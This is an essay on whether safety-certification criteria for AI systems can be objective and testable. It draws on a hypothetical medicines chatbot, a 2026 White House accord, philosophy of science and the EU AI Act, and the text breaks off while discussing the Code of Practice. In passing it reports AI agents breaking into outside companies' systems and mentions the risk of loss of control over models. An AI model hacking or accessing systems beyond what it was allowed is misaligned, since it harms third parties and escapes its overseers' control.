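# Objectivity and Testability of the Criteria for Certifying AI Systems as Safe

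## What it means to certify an AI system as safe

Certification is a formal statement by a responsible body that something meets stated criteria. In many countries, aircraft, lifts and medical devices need a certificate before the public may use them. Regulators, AI developers and auditing firms are now working out what a comparable certificate for AI systems would have to be based on. This is harder than testing a lift cable by loading it until it snaps, because people ask AI systems questions that nobody foresaw, and developers may change the systems every few weeks.

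Calling a system safe because it has a certificate requires judging both that meeting the criterion makes a system safe enough for its intended use and that this system meets it. The first judgment can be wrong even when the second is right, since a system may comfortably meet a criterion that is too lax. The first rests on argument and the second on evidence, so it is fair to ask of any safety criterion whether people who disagree about it can debate it, and whether evidence could show that a system fails it.

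Suppose a hypothetical chatbot that answers the public's questions about medicines can be certified only if it gives dangerous dosing advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If it holds 200,000 conversations a month, it could stay just inside the limit and still give dangerous advice in almost 200 of them. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on what its users would do without it, since some would ask a pharmacist and others would guess.

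### The basic terms

A criterion is a stated condition that a system, model or company must meet to be certified. A standard is a published document that collects criteria, often with methods for checking them, so that many organisations can use the same ones. For example, the limit of 1 in 1,000 is a criterion, and a document that set this limit for every medicines chatbot, defined "dangerous" and specified how to sample the conversations would be a standard.

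An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The result, say 3 dangerous answers in 5,000 test conversations, becomes a pass or a fail only when someone compares it with a criterion. In an audit, an auditor examines evidence and concludes whether a system or company meets the criteria. The evidence may include evaluation results, company records and interviews with staff, and the auditor may never run a test.

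Certification adds a public commitment. An audit can end in a confidential report to a company's board, whereas a certifier puts its name to a statement that customers, insurers or regulators may act on. Accreditation is the formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial enough to do this work. Conformity assessment is the process of checking a product or organisation against a standard or legal requirement.

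Non-specialists use these terms loosely, which tends to favour the seller. When a developer announces that outside experts evaluated its model, the public learns that a test took place but not what would have counted as failing.

### Products, models and management systems

The meaning of a certificate also depends on whether it covers a product, a model or a company's management system. The medicines chatbot is a product, offered to the public for a stated use. It combines a model with the instructions, filters and drug database that its developer has built around it. The model is the underlying trained network. The developer may have licensed it from another company, and the same model may also run a homework tutor and a tool for writing software. The management system is the set of procedures by which a company runs its affairs. These determine, for example, who approves an update, who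 reads complaints and how soon a pharmacist looks into a reported error.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 makes sense only for the product, because a better filter could halve the rate of dangerous advice without any change to the model, and a careless instruction could double it. A criterion for the model has to hold across uses its developer cannot list in advance, so it more naturally concerns what the model can do, whoever uses it, for example whether it could help an amateur make a chemical weapon.

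A certificate for the management system covers the company's conduct. In principle, a company could earn one while its chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 100, as long as it ran its procedures as the standard required. A customer who reads the certificate as a verdict on the chatbot would therefore be misled. Such certificates are still useful because good procedures may catch faults in future versions, whereas a product test applies only to the version tested.

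Some firms now sell both kinds of check together. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, and AIUC, a start-up that writes criteria for AI. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1. A SOC 2 examination is an accountant's report on a company's controls over matters such as data security. AIUC-1 is a framework that includes technical tests of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Testers repeat their work every quarter, which is sensible for a product that keeps changing. AIUC drew up the framework with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Detailed criteria for auditing AI are therefore already on the market,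 but broad consultation with industry does not show whether they are good criteria.

### From wording to revision

People have to do several things with a criterion before it can support a certificate, and each can go wrong in a different way.

Suppose a criterion allows an AI system to give dangerous dosing advice in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations. "Dangerous dosing advice" clearly includes telling an adult to take twice the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, but it is unclear whether it includes telling a patient that one missed tablet does not matter, which is harmless for some medicines and risky for others. The criterion also has to specify which conversations count. If only 1 conversation in 20 mentions doses, a limit of 1 in 1,000 across all conversations would allow dangerous advice in 1 of every 50 conversations about doses. A developer could also meet the limit more easily by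 attracting users who want to chat about something else.

The next step is measurement. Testers have to write or collect test conversations, decide how closely these should resemble real patients' conversations, and find pharmacists to grade the answers. If the test questions come from a textbook while real users misspell drug names and leave out their age, the testers will not have measured the danger to users.

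When testers run the test, they have to decide how many conversations are enough, because a small sample may contain no dangerous answers by chance.

A test result alone does not certify a chatbot as safe. Someone must also argue that the chatbot's behavior in the test predicts how it will behave with the public next month. That argument relies on assumptions the test did not establish, such as that next month's users will ask similar questions and that the developer will not swap the underlying model before then. Outsiders check the evidence and the argument because the developer wants the chatbot to pass, but what they can find depends on what the developer lets them see.

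Finally, criteria need revision. Doctors may report a kind of harm that the definition of "dangerous" left out, or every chatbot may meet the limit, so that it no longer separates careful developers from careless ones. The certifier then has to repair or withdraw the criterion and decide what happens to the certificates based on it.

### Two conditions on a criterion

A criterion is open to debate if the criterion and the reasons for it are public enough for informed people to challenge them and get an answer. It is testable if some obtainable evidence would show that a system does not meet it. This definition does not require evidence that would prove a system meets the criterion, which may be far harder to get and, for some criteria, may never be available.

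The two conditions are independent. A criterion can satisfy both or neither, and it can satisfy either one alone.

Suppose that the developer of the medicines chatbot publishes its limit of 1 in 1,000 and explains that telephone advice lines make dangerous errors about as often. Both conditions then hold. A pharmacist can object that the comparison is too generous to the chatbot, because a nurse on the telephone asks follow-up questions and the chatbot does not, and the developer has to reply or change the limit. Evidence can also count against the chatbot. If it gave dangerous advice in 50 of 10,000 representative conversations, five times the permitted rate, hardly anyone would still claim that it met the limit. Meeting both conditions lets people find out what is wrong with the limit and with the chatbot, but it does not make 1 in 1,000 the right limit.

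If the criterion were "the risk is appropriate" instead of a limit, no count of dangerous answers could contradict it, because a defender could always reply that the observed rate is appropriate. People could still debate who bears the risk, what benefit the chatbot brings and how it compares with the alternatives. Adding a level of risk and a way to measure it would fix this, and people could then debate what is appropriate by discussing where to set the level.

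A cut-off on an undisclosed test has the opposite fault, because it is testable but outsiders cannot debate it. Suppose a developer picks a test, keeps its contents secret, and certifies any version of the chatbot that scores at least 90. Those who hold the test can establish that a version scoring 84 fails, but outsiders do not know what the questions cover or why the cut-off is 90 rather than 99. There is a decent argument for some secrecy, since a developer who knows the exact questions can train the chatbot to answer those and little else. But schools keep exam papers secret until the day and still publish the syllabus and the pass mark. A certifier could likewise withhold the questions while publishing what they cover, how graders mark the answers and the reason for the cut-off.

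The last criterion, that "management is satisfied", can be tested only as a claim about management. If a director wrote a memo saying she was not satisfied, the memo would be evidence about her opinion, not about the chatbot's safety. The chatbot could give any number of dangerous answers and still meet the criterion as long as management stayed satisfied. Outsiders cannot debate the criterion either, because management has given no reasons for its satisfaction that they could challenge. Few companies would publish such a criterion, but a release decision that rests on the unexplained judgment of senior staff is much the same.

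### The White House Accord of September 2026

These distinctions have become pressing because the largest American AI companies have promised to let outsiders check their safety work. On 29 September 2026, after months of AI agents breaking into outside companies' systems, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

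Under the accord, each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as their developers want) in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team is to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that developers have so far done much of the safety testing of their own models, so the promise of an outside assessor is a real change.

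The accord gives the assessor a thin criterion. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the assessor examines whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended. If the makers of the medicines chatbot intended their filter to catch only tenfold overdoses, a filter that catches all of them operates as intended even if the chatbot still recommends double doses. An assessor can test the criterion only if the company has written down what it intended, and outsiders can debate it only if the company has also published that document and its reasons. None of the four commitments includes publication. Because the clause is about controls, the assessment is also closer to a check of a management system than to a verdict on a model.

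A firmer commitment requires the companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". A single confirmed break-in by a model at an unrelated company would be strong evidence of failure, whatever the developer later said about its intentions.

Beyond this, the accord specifies no criteria. It does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, and it sets no penalties, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. Desai adds that it does not define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check the text for these omissions. One auditor of the medicines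 chatbot might confirm that the filter is switched on, while another might measure the rate of dangerous answers, and both could report that the controls operate as intended.

A defender of the accord could reply that a page of principles should not specify test methods, and that fixing criteria too early might lock in bad tests. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring likens the audit clause to California's new laws on AI auditors and warns that competitors who set standards together may face antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

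The White House added dates after meeting with the companies on 3 December 2026. It announced that the companies would hire their external auditors by 31 December and have "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). As CNA reports it, the announcement includes no criteria for the auditors to apply. On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it sets its own minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess.

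## What makes a safety criterion objective

When an auditor has only a company's own intentions to go by, as under the White House Accord, even a scrupulous audit can be criticized as not objective. The critic might mean that nobody else can repeat the auditor's checks, that the auditor used personal judgment where a rule should have decided, or that outsiders never had a chance to object. A scheme can avoid one of these problems and still have another.

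Certifiers have to rely on senses of "objective" that concern how people reach and check a judgment. In everyday speech, a claim is objective if it gets the facts right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains that the word then describes success. This sense is little help to certifiers, because they cannot look up the true rate of dangerous advice and compare it with the test result. It also does not fit the criterion itself, because a limit of 1 in 1,000 can be too lax or too strict but cannot be false.

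### Tests that others can repeat

The philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientific theories must be falsifiable, held that a scientific statement is objective because different people can test it. idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) quotes him crediting objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" rather than to an individual scientist's attempt to be impartial. When a scientist is certain that a theory is unassailable, competitors will take that certainty as a challenge.

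Tests that others can repeat suit certification, since developers can hardly be impartial about their own products. If a developer is convinced that its medicines chatbot is safe, this does little harm as long as a regulator, a hospital or a rival can run the same test and publish a different result.

Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, gives the idea a more exact form for computer systems. He writes eff(T) for the efficiency of a set of test cases T, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the set explores the behaviour relevant to the property in question. The score sc(T, R) measures how likely it is, given the system's responses R, that the system has the property. His requirement is that

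if eff(T1) = eff(T2), then sc(T1, R1) ≈ sc(T2, R2).

If a safety criterion is objective, two equally thorough tests should give similar scores, no matter who chose the questions. If one laboratory finds dangerous advice in 4 of 10,000 conversations with a chatbot, and another finds it in 40 of 10,000 using a supposedly equivalent set of questions, then either the two sets were not equally thorough or the score depends on who wrote the questions. A certifier should find out which before certifying the chatbot.

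People can still dispute a bad result from a repeatable test. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a theory in isolation, so they can blame a failed prediction on a faulty instrument or a wrong assumption. A developer whose chatbot fails can say, sometimes correctly, that the graders were too strict or that the laboratory forgot to switch on the filter. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, replied to a later version of this worry that scientists can settle such disputes by calibrating their instruments and ruling out sources of error. A laboratory could calibrate its graders by slipping in answers that a panel of pharmacists has already classified. The developer and the laboratory should agree on this check before the test, because afterwards the developer knows which objections would change the result in its favor.

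### Rules in place of judgment

People also call a procedure objective when it leaves nothing to the discretion of the person carrying it out. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this mechanical objectivity. The Nixon administration aimed for this kind of objectivity when it tied Social Security payments to the consumer price index, so that increases would come automatically instead of through political bargaining.

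Certifiers outside AI rely heavily on such rules. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) describes how European manufacturers certify machinery with electronic safety functions. For random faults, the standards set a maximum probability of failure. An independent body checks that the manufacturer has met the requirements, and its inspectors have little room to favor a manufacturer they like.

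The historian Theodore Porter studied British actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers, and concluded that officials turn to numbers because their authority is weak. Experts whom the public distrusts can't just announce their judgment, as those with more standing can. They have to open their decisions to scrutiny, and a calculation is easier to defend than an opinion. If Porter is right, an AI developer's new enthusiasm for numerical criteria may reflect public distrust more than better measurement.

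Strict rules work badly where cases differ. A rule that counts every dose above the printed maximum as dangerous would penalise a chatbot for correctly explaining a higher dose that a palliative care doctor had prescribed. Detailed standards can also lead firms to attend more to compliance than to understanding their risks. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) describes this "box ticking" in industries such as nuclear power and the railways.

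Applying a criterion by rule does not remove the value judgments built into it. The consumer price index rests on the assumption that if a shopper prefers one basket of goods to another, that basket is better for her, which many people would dispute. A clerk who applies the index passes on its designers' judgment. Similarly, a grader who follows a certifier's marking scheme exactly passes on the judgments of whoever designed the scheme.

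### Criticism that can change the result

The philosopher Helen Longino agreed with Popper about public testing and asked what a community needs for its criticism to be effective. On her account, a method of inquiry is objective to the degree that it permits "transformative criticism", meaning criticism that can change what the community believes or does. This requires venues for criticism, public standards, uptake of criticism and equality of intellectual authority. Longino was writing about science, but one can also ask whether a certification scheme meets each of these norms.

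| Norm | Question to ask of the scheme | How the medicines chatbot's certifier could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Venues for criticism | Is there a recognised place to object to a criterion or a certificate? | Pharmacists can complain only to the developer's customer service desk. |
| Public standards | Do critics know by what standards the certifier will judge an objection? | The certifier dismisses a complaint as "not material" and has never defined the term. |
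| Uptake of criticism | Do good objections change criteria, and do the others get a reasoned answer? | The certifier thanks every critic and never replies to the argument. |
| Equality of intellectual authority | Does an argument count for the same whoever makes it? | The developer's engineer can reopen a verdict, and an equally qualified hospital pharmacist cannot. |

Uptake is probably the best of these to investigate first. A certifier can set up a complaints page in an afternoon, but to show uptake it needs a record of objections, answers and changes. If a certifier has never changed anything, its criteria may have been good from the start, but then its published answers should show where the critics went wrong.

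The meetings on standards promised in the White House Accord could become a venue for criticism if outsiders can take part.

Equality of authority is the most contentious norm. Longino limits it to qualified practitioners, which raises the question of who is qualified. A patient cannot check a pharmacist's grading but may know much better than the pharmacist how a frightened parent words a question. A certifier could reasonably give patients a full say over which conversations to test and a smaller say over pharmacology. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also raises the objection that opening science to more people does not guarantee more reliable theories or better decisions. This objection is correct, so a certification scheme needs tests as well as critics.

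A developer that dislikes a criterion could also use criticism to cause delay, raising one objection after another until everyone gives up. Public standards help because they allow a certifier to dismiss a poor objection, as long as the certifier explains why.

### How bad mistakes set the standard of proof

A certifier with repeatable tests, clear rules and attentive critics still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision requires an ethical judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one risks a mistake, and the evidence should be stronger when the mistake would be worse. In his example, we should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such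 mistakes inductive risk.

A little algebra shows how this works for a certificate. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the medicines chatbot is unsafe, meaning that its true rate of dangerous advice is above the limit. Let H be the cost of wrongly approving an unsafe chatbot and B the cost of wrongly refusing a safe one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Approving then has an expected cost of p × H, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Approving is the better choice when

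p × H < (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p < B / (B + H).

Suppose that after testing there is still a 5% probability that the chatbot is unsafe. A regulator who thinks wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as wrongful refusal should approve only if that probability is below 1/100, or 1%, so she refuses. If she thought it 9 times as bad, her limit would be 1/10, or 10%, and she would approve. Each decision minimizes expected loss. If B is 1, refusing has an expected loss of 0.95, while approving has an expected loss of 4.95 when H is 99 and 0.45 when H is 9.

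Two regulators could therefore agree on every fact about the chatbot and reach opposite verdicts. One might be thinking of users who would otherwise call a pharmacist, and the other of users who would guess. A survey of users might resolve that disagreement. But the regulators might also agree about the users and still disagree about how many people should go without good advice to prevent one poisoning, which a survey could not resolve.

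The formula is crude because it gives a loss or harm the same weight whoever bears it, although the developer loses most of the money from a wrongful refusal and patients suffer most of the harm from a wrongful approval. It also leaves out the option of testing for another month. Still, anyone who issues or refuses a certificate assumes some ratio of H to B, even if they have never thought about it.

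Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. A hypothesis may have many uses, with different stakes in each, so scientists should report its probability and leave the decision to others. This is good advice for a testing laboratory, which can report only the 5%, but not for a certifier, because issuing a certificate means accepting the hypothesis that the system meets the criterion.

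Even the laboratory's 5% involves judgment. Suppose the test results are 19 times as likely from a safe chatbot as from an unsafe one. A tester who initially thought the chatbot was equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the probability that it is unsafe at 5%. A colleague who started at 10%, perhaps because the developer's earlier products were good, would end at about 0.6% and approve the chatbot even under the stricter limit. The laboratory can show this judgment by reporting the factor of 19 separately from the starting probability.

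In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele extends Rudner's conclusion to scientists who advise governments. She argues that they have to make value judgments for practical reasons, including the form in which they must communicate their results. An evaluator who has to describe messy results as "low", "medium" or "high" risk faces the same problem. The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists can largely avoid such judgments by expressing their uncertainty carefully. A certifier could partly follow his advice by publishing the uncertainty alongside the certificate, though buyers may look only at the certificate.

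Isaac Levi, another critic of Rudner, pointed out in 1960 that scientists who join a profession commit themselves to its standards of inference, such as the convention of rejecting a hypothesis at the 5% significance level, so they need not weigh consequences each time. Certification can work the same way. A certifier who applies a published limit of 1% does not have to form a view about H and B, because whoever set the limit has already done so.

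Measuring a risk can require value judgments, as can setting the limit for what counts as safe. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recounts how philosophers tried to reserve the justification of scientific claims for reason and evidence alone. Her work on dioxin, a toxic chemical, shows why this is difficult. Researchers who had given dioxin to rats had to classify tissue samples as benign or cancerous, and experts often disagreed. They then had to extrapolate from the high doses in the experiment to more realistic low ones. At both stages, they had to choose how cautious to be before anyone asked whether dioxin was safe enough.

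The same can happen when pharmacists grade a chatbot. Suppose they find 6 clearly dangerous answers and 8 doubtful ones in 10,000 conversations. Counting the doubtful answers as harmless gives a rate of 0.6 in 1,000, which is within the chatbot's limit, while counting them as dangerous gives 1.4 in 1,000, which is over it. Leaving sampling error aside, how the graders classify the doubtful answers decides whether the chatbot meets the limit, and they may not have known what the limit was.

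Douglas allows values an indirect role, in deciding how much evidence is enough, but not a direct one, in which they replace evidence. Under her rule, a grader may count doubtful answers as dangerous because a missed overdose is worse than a false alarm, but may not count them as harmless because the developer needs its certificate soon. Critics object that the distinction is unclear, since someone who wants the chatbot to fail can choose methods that tend to fail it and justify them as cautious. Certifiers can reduce this problem by fixing the rule for doubtful answers before grading begins and publishing the totals with those answers counted each way.

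### Questions that science cannot answer

In 1972, the physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation. He estimated that directly detecting a slight rise in mutations would take an experiment with about eight billion mice.

Very rare failures of AI systems raise the same problem. Sifakis notes that random testing cannot in practice guarantee fewer than one failure in 100 million hours, a level of reliability that safety engineers sometimes want. A single system would need more than 11,000 years to run that many hours. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need over a year, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

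A criterion of one failure in 100 million hours is still testable, since three failures in the first million hours would count heavily against the system. But direct testing cannot show that a system meets the criterion, so certifiers who adopt it should explain what other evidence they will accept.

The choice of H and B is trans-scientific for a different reason. A true failure rate exists, even if measuring it is impractical, but no experiment of any size could show how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful approval. Developers are therefore wrong to call the choice of a limit purely technical, because nobody has technical expertise that could settle it.

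### Defining "safe" and arguing about it

Writers on AI disagree about whether ideas of safety that nobody can yet measure belong in engineering. Sifakis thinks they don't. He argues that anyone who claims a system has a property must define that property rigorously and give usable criteria that could show the claim to be false. He calls claims without them "technically irrelevant chatter". Traffic rules meet his standard because software can check the record of a simulated drive for violations. He thinks "responsible AI" fails it because fairness, transparency and accountability are difficult, if not impossible, to specify and test. He calls alignment with human values "completely unfounded", since nobody understands how people's values produce their decisions. He also fears that moving from objective criteria to ethical rules will start a "bogus and irrational debate".

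His demand seems right for anything that appears on a certificate, but he is too pessimistic about language models. He thinks testing them rigorously is almost impossible, partly because nobody can specify the correct relation between prompts and responses. The certifier of a medicines chatbot does not need such a general specification. Two pharmacists can usually agree on whether an answer recommends more than the maximum dose in a named reference book. His other doubt, which is harder to answer, is that testers need a sample of conversations that covers the situations that matter, and with natural language they have no obvious way to tell when they have one.

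Sifakis's approach also requires more debate than he seems to want. Where no program can judge a test result, he allows human experts to do it, provided that their criteria are unambiguous and justifiable. But other people may not accept the experts' justification. If experts testing a chatbot justify counting only overdoses as dangerous, a doctor may reply that the chatbot could also kill someone by telling them to stop taking their insulin.

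Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, think that such arguments are a large part of AI safety. They consider "safe" vague in much the way that "heap" is. If someone removes sand from a heap grain by grain, there is no obvious point at which it stops being a heap. They find that AI researchers respond to this vagueness in different ways. Some assume that there is a correct boundary to discover, and try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Others doubt that any scheme could capture everything people value, and defend the right to refuse a system outright. Still others treat the boundary as a community's convention, and write definitions, for example of bias, meant to produce fair outcomes.

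Dobbe and colleagues find each response incomplete. Behaviour may reveal little about preferences, and collecting data on it may require intrusive surveillance. Refusal may stop a bad system without producing a better arrangement. Engineers and the public may mean quite different things by "fair". Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to settle vague points with the people affected and to keep channels for dissent open throughout a system's life. If no consensus emerges, they think not building the system should remain an option.

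A safety criterion for a medical chatbot might specify whether it may tell a patient that one missed tablet does not matter. Medical data can show how often a missed dose of each medicine causes harm, but not whether sparing thousands of people needless worry justifies a small risk to a few of them. The people put at risk might reasonably expect to be asked.

Dobbe and colleagues are less helpful when the certifier has to decide. They describe a tension between including enough people and reaching a resolution, but they do not say how much discussion is enough. A developer who wanted to avoid a measurable limit could cite their paper to justify consulting indefinitely. This would be a misuse, because they also expect the parties to agree on variables and criteria for measuring outcomes.

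David Manheim argued in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023) that checking a language model's safety was meaningless without a standard that the model could fail to meet. Engineers verify products against such standards. For example, they may rate a metal rod for a certain load, temperature and length of time, and a rod that bends under those conditions fails. Manheim argued that language models had no comparable standard, and that any model released to the public without one was unsafe.

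Readers objected that a rod is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. People can also talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, though there is no safety standard for grizzly bears. Another reader pointed out that outside testers had tried and failed to make OpenAI's GPT-4 do dangerous things, which is surely some evidence about its safety. Manheim then agreed that a thing can be safe or unsafe without anyone knowing it, and restated his point as one about claims. He said that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without being able to say what would make it unsafe in that respect.

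This version withstands the objections, and the bear example supports it, because everyone knows what an unsafe bear does. It is also easier to satisfy than Sifakis's demand, because testers can start with a plain description of the failure and make it more precise later.

These writers could mostly work together on the medicines chatbot. Manheim would have the developer define a dangerous answer, Dobbe and colleagues would give patients and pharmacists a say in the definition, and Sifakis would not call it a criterion until graders could apply it. They would disagree about a requirement such as "respects the patient's autonomy", which nobody yet knows how to grade. Sifakis would remove it, while Dobbe and colleagues would keep discussing it. The requirement does not belong on a certificate yet, but nobody will work out how to grade it if everyone stops discussing it.

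### Whether values make a criterion subjective

A sceptic could argue that if a limit depends on H and B, and H and B depend on someone's values, then the criterion and every certificate based on it are subjective.

Kaas and Habli answer half of this well by distinguishing the choice of a safety threshold, which is a value judgment, from the claim that a system meets it, which is a description. If an inspector finds that a lift's cables are a hundred times as strong as the load requires, that finding is not a matter of opinion, even if someone else thinks they should be a thousand times as strong. Similarly, the regulators who disagree about the chatbot can agree that 5% is above a limit of 1% and below a limit of 10%.

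Kaas and Habli acknowledge that the separation is less clear in practice than in theory, because two people may disagree about whether the same evidence meets the threshold. The pharmacists' 8 doubtful answers are an example. Part of the problem is that calling an answer "dangerous" both describes and condemns it. A certifier who has to justify the limit to the public therefore also has to justify the marking scheme.

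People can criticise a ratio of H to B in ways that would make no sense for a preference for tea over coffee. This counts against the sceptic's possible reply that values are only preferences, so giving reasons for them is pointless. Suppose a developer puts H at 9 times B but counts only the compensation it expects to pay. A critic adds the injuries that nobody would sue over and arrives at 99 times B. The developer can dispute the critic's figures, but it can hardly say that the injuries are a matter of taste. Critics can also look for inconsistency. A regulator who accepts a 10% probability that a telephone advice line is unsafe, but only 1% for a chatbot that does the same job, should be able to explain the difference.

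Some disagreement will remain, though it may not affect the verdict. Suppose two well-informed people settle on ratios of 20 and 60. Their limits are about 4.8% and 1.6%, so both would refuse the chatbot at a probability of 5%. At that probability, approval makes sense only to someone who thinks wrongful approval is less than 19 times as bad as wrongful refusal. A certifier could publish that figure with its decision so that readers could see whether their own values would change the result.

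A more practical worry about letting values in is that people will abuse the permission. Tobacco companies have sponsored research biased in their favour, and an AI developer could similarly present a convenient limit as a considered value judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry suggests that, without a general theory of which values are harmful, the ideal of value-free science may still serve as a first approximation. That is reasonable advice for a grader, who should not be thinking about the developer's revenue, but it would be bad advice for whoever sets the limit. They have to assume some ratio of H to B, and nobody can check it if they claim to have assumed none.

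A safety criterion can depend on values and still be objective enough for certification, provided that it is open to debate. If a company sets its own limit without explaining it to anyone, the limit reflects little more than the company's preference, even if every laboratory that tests the system agrees that it passes.

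## Criteria in laws and technical standards

Most AI laws and standards let the company that builds a system decide how safe it must be. They differ in whether the company must record that decision before testing, defend it to an outsider or publish it. A vague criterion such as "acceptable risk" can therefore become testable because of another requirement in the same text. But a law can also require an exact calculation without specifying what result counts as failing.

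### "Acceptable" and "appropriate" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on the companies (called "providers") that put high-risk systems on the market under their own names. These systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or recognises people's faces from a distance.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to identify a system's hazards, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give users the information they need. These measures must ensure that the remaining risk, called the residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The Act does not define "acceptable", and the provider makes the first judgment of whether the risk is acceptable.

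That phrase is no more testable by itself than "the risk is appropriate". If software that ranks job applicants wrongly rejects 1 in 20 qualified people who took time off to raise children, the provider can reply that it judged this risk acceptable.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The criterion must therefore be testable, but the provider chooses the threshold. For example, if a provider sets a limit of 1 wrongful rejection in 50 before testing, an inspector who finds 1 in 20 has evidence that the system fails.

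Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means that a system keeps working despite errors and unusual inputs. The Act again sets no level, but it requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competing products wrongly reject 1 applicant in 100, a provider whose product wrongly rejects 1 in 20 will have trouble arguing that its accuracy is appropriate. This comparison makes the word partly testable, but it doesn't help when every product on the market is poor.

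The Act does less to open these choices to debate. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so an employer who buys the ranking software will see the figure. They put the full risk assessment in technical documentation, which authorities can demand but the public cannot. A rejected applicant who would consider a limit of 1 in 50 too lax may therefore never learn that it was used.

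The vague wording is reasonable because the same articles cover exam marking and border control, and no single error rate would suit both. The legislators left the detail to technical standards, which is sensible if the standards contain it.

### Harmonised standards and the routes to market

European standards bodies write technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

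Without a standard, the provider of the ranking software has to explain why its limit of 1 in 50 is appropriate. The presumption shifts the burden to critics, who have to explain why a system that follows the standard still falls short. Every product built to a flawed standard would benefit from this presumption, so it matters who can read a draft and object.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., September 2025) described the work on standards as complex and unfinished, and noted that no detailed scheme for conformity assessment existed yet. EU legislators have since postponed the duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses to December 2027. Even finished standards may contain few numbers. A standard for all high-risk systems can set out how providers should choose and justify an error rate, but it can hardly specify the right rate for each use.

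For most of those listed uses, including hiring and education, providers assess themselves under Annex VI. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and can then sell the system without showing the evidence to an outsider.

Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments, examines the quality management system and the documentation. It can demand more evidence, and it runs its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If it refuses a certificate, it must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

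The Act reserves Annex VII mainly for biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely or infer their emotions. Even for these systems, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose self-assessment. A weak standard could therefore set a lax criterion and also let the provider avoid the outside assessor who might have noticed the problem.

Both annexes use the same criteria, so a notified body also has to decide what "acceptable" means. But the provider has to persuade an assessor, who can ask why the limit is 1 in 50 and reject a poor answer. Criticism can therefore change the result, though only the provider and the assessor take part. Self-assessment has no such exchange before release. It still creates a record, so if the ranking software later turns out to reject parents unfairly, an authority can compare what the provider promised with what it did.

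### Measurable tiers in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

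The Code sets out in more detail than Article 9 how a developer must decide whether a risk is "acceptable". For each systemic risk, the developer has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer also has to explain and justify how it uses the tiers to make that decision. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Tiers are compulsory for a few risks that the Code names, including help with biological weapons and loss of control over the model. For other risks, a developer may use a different criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

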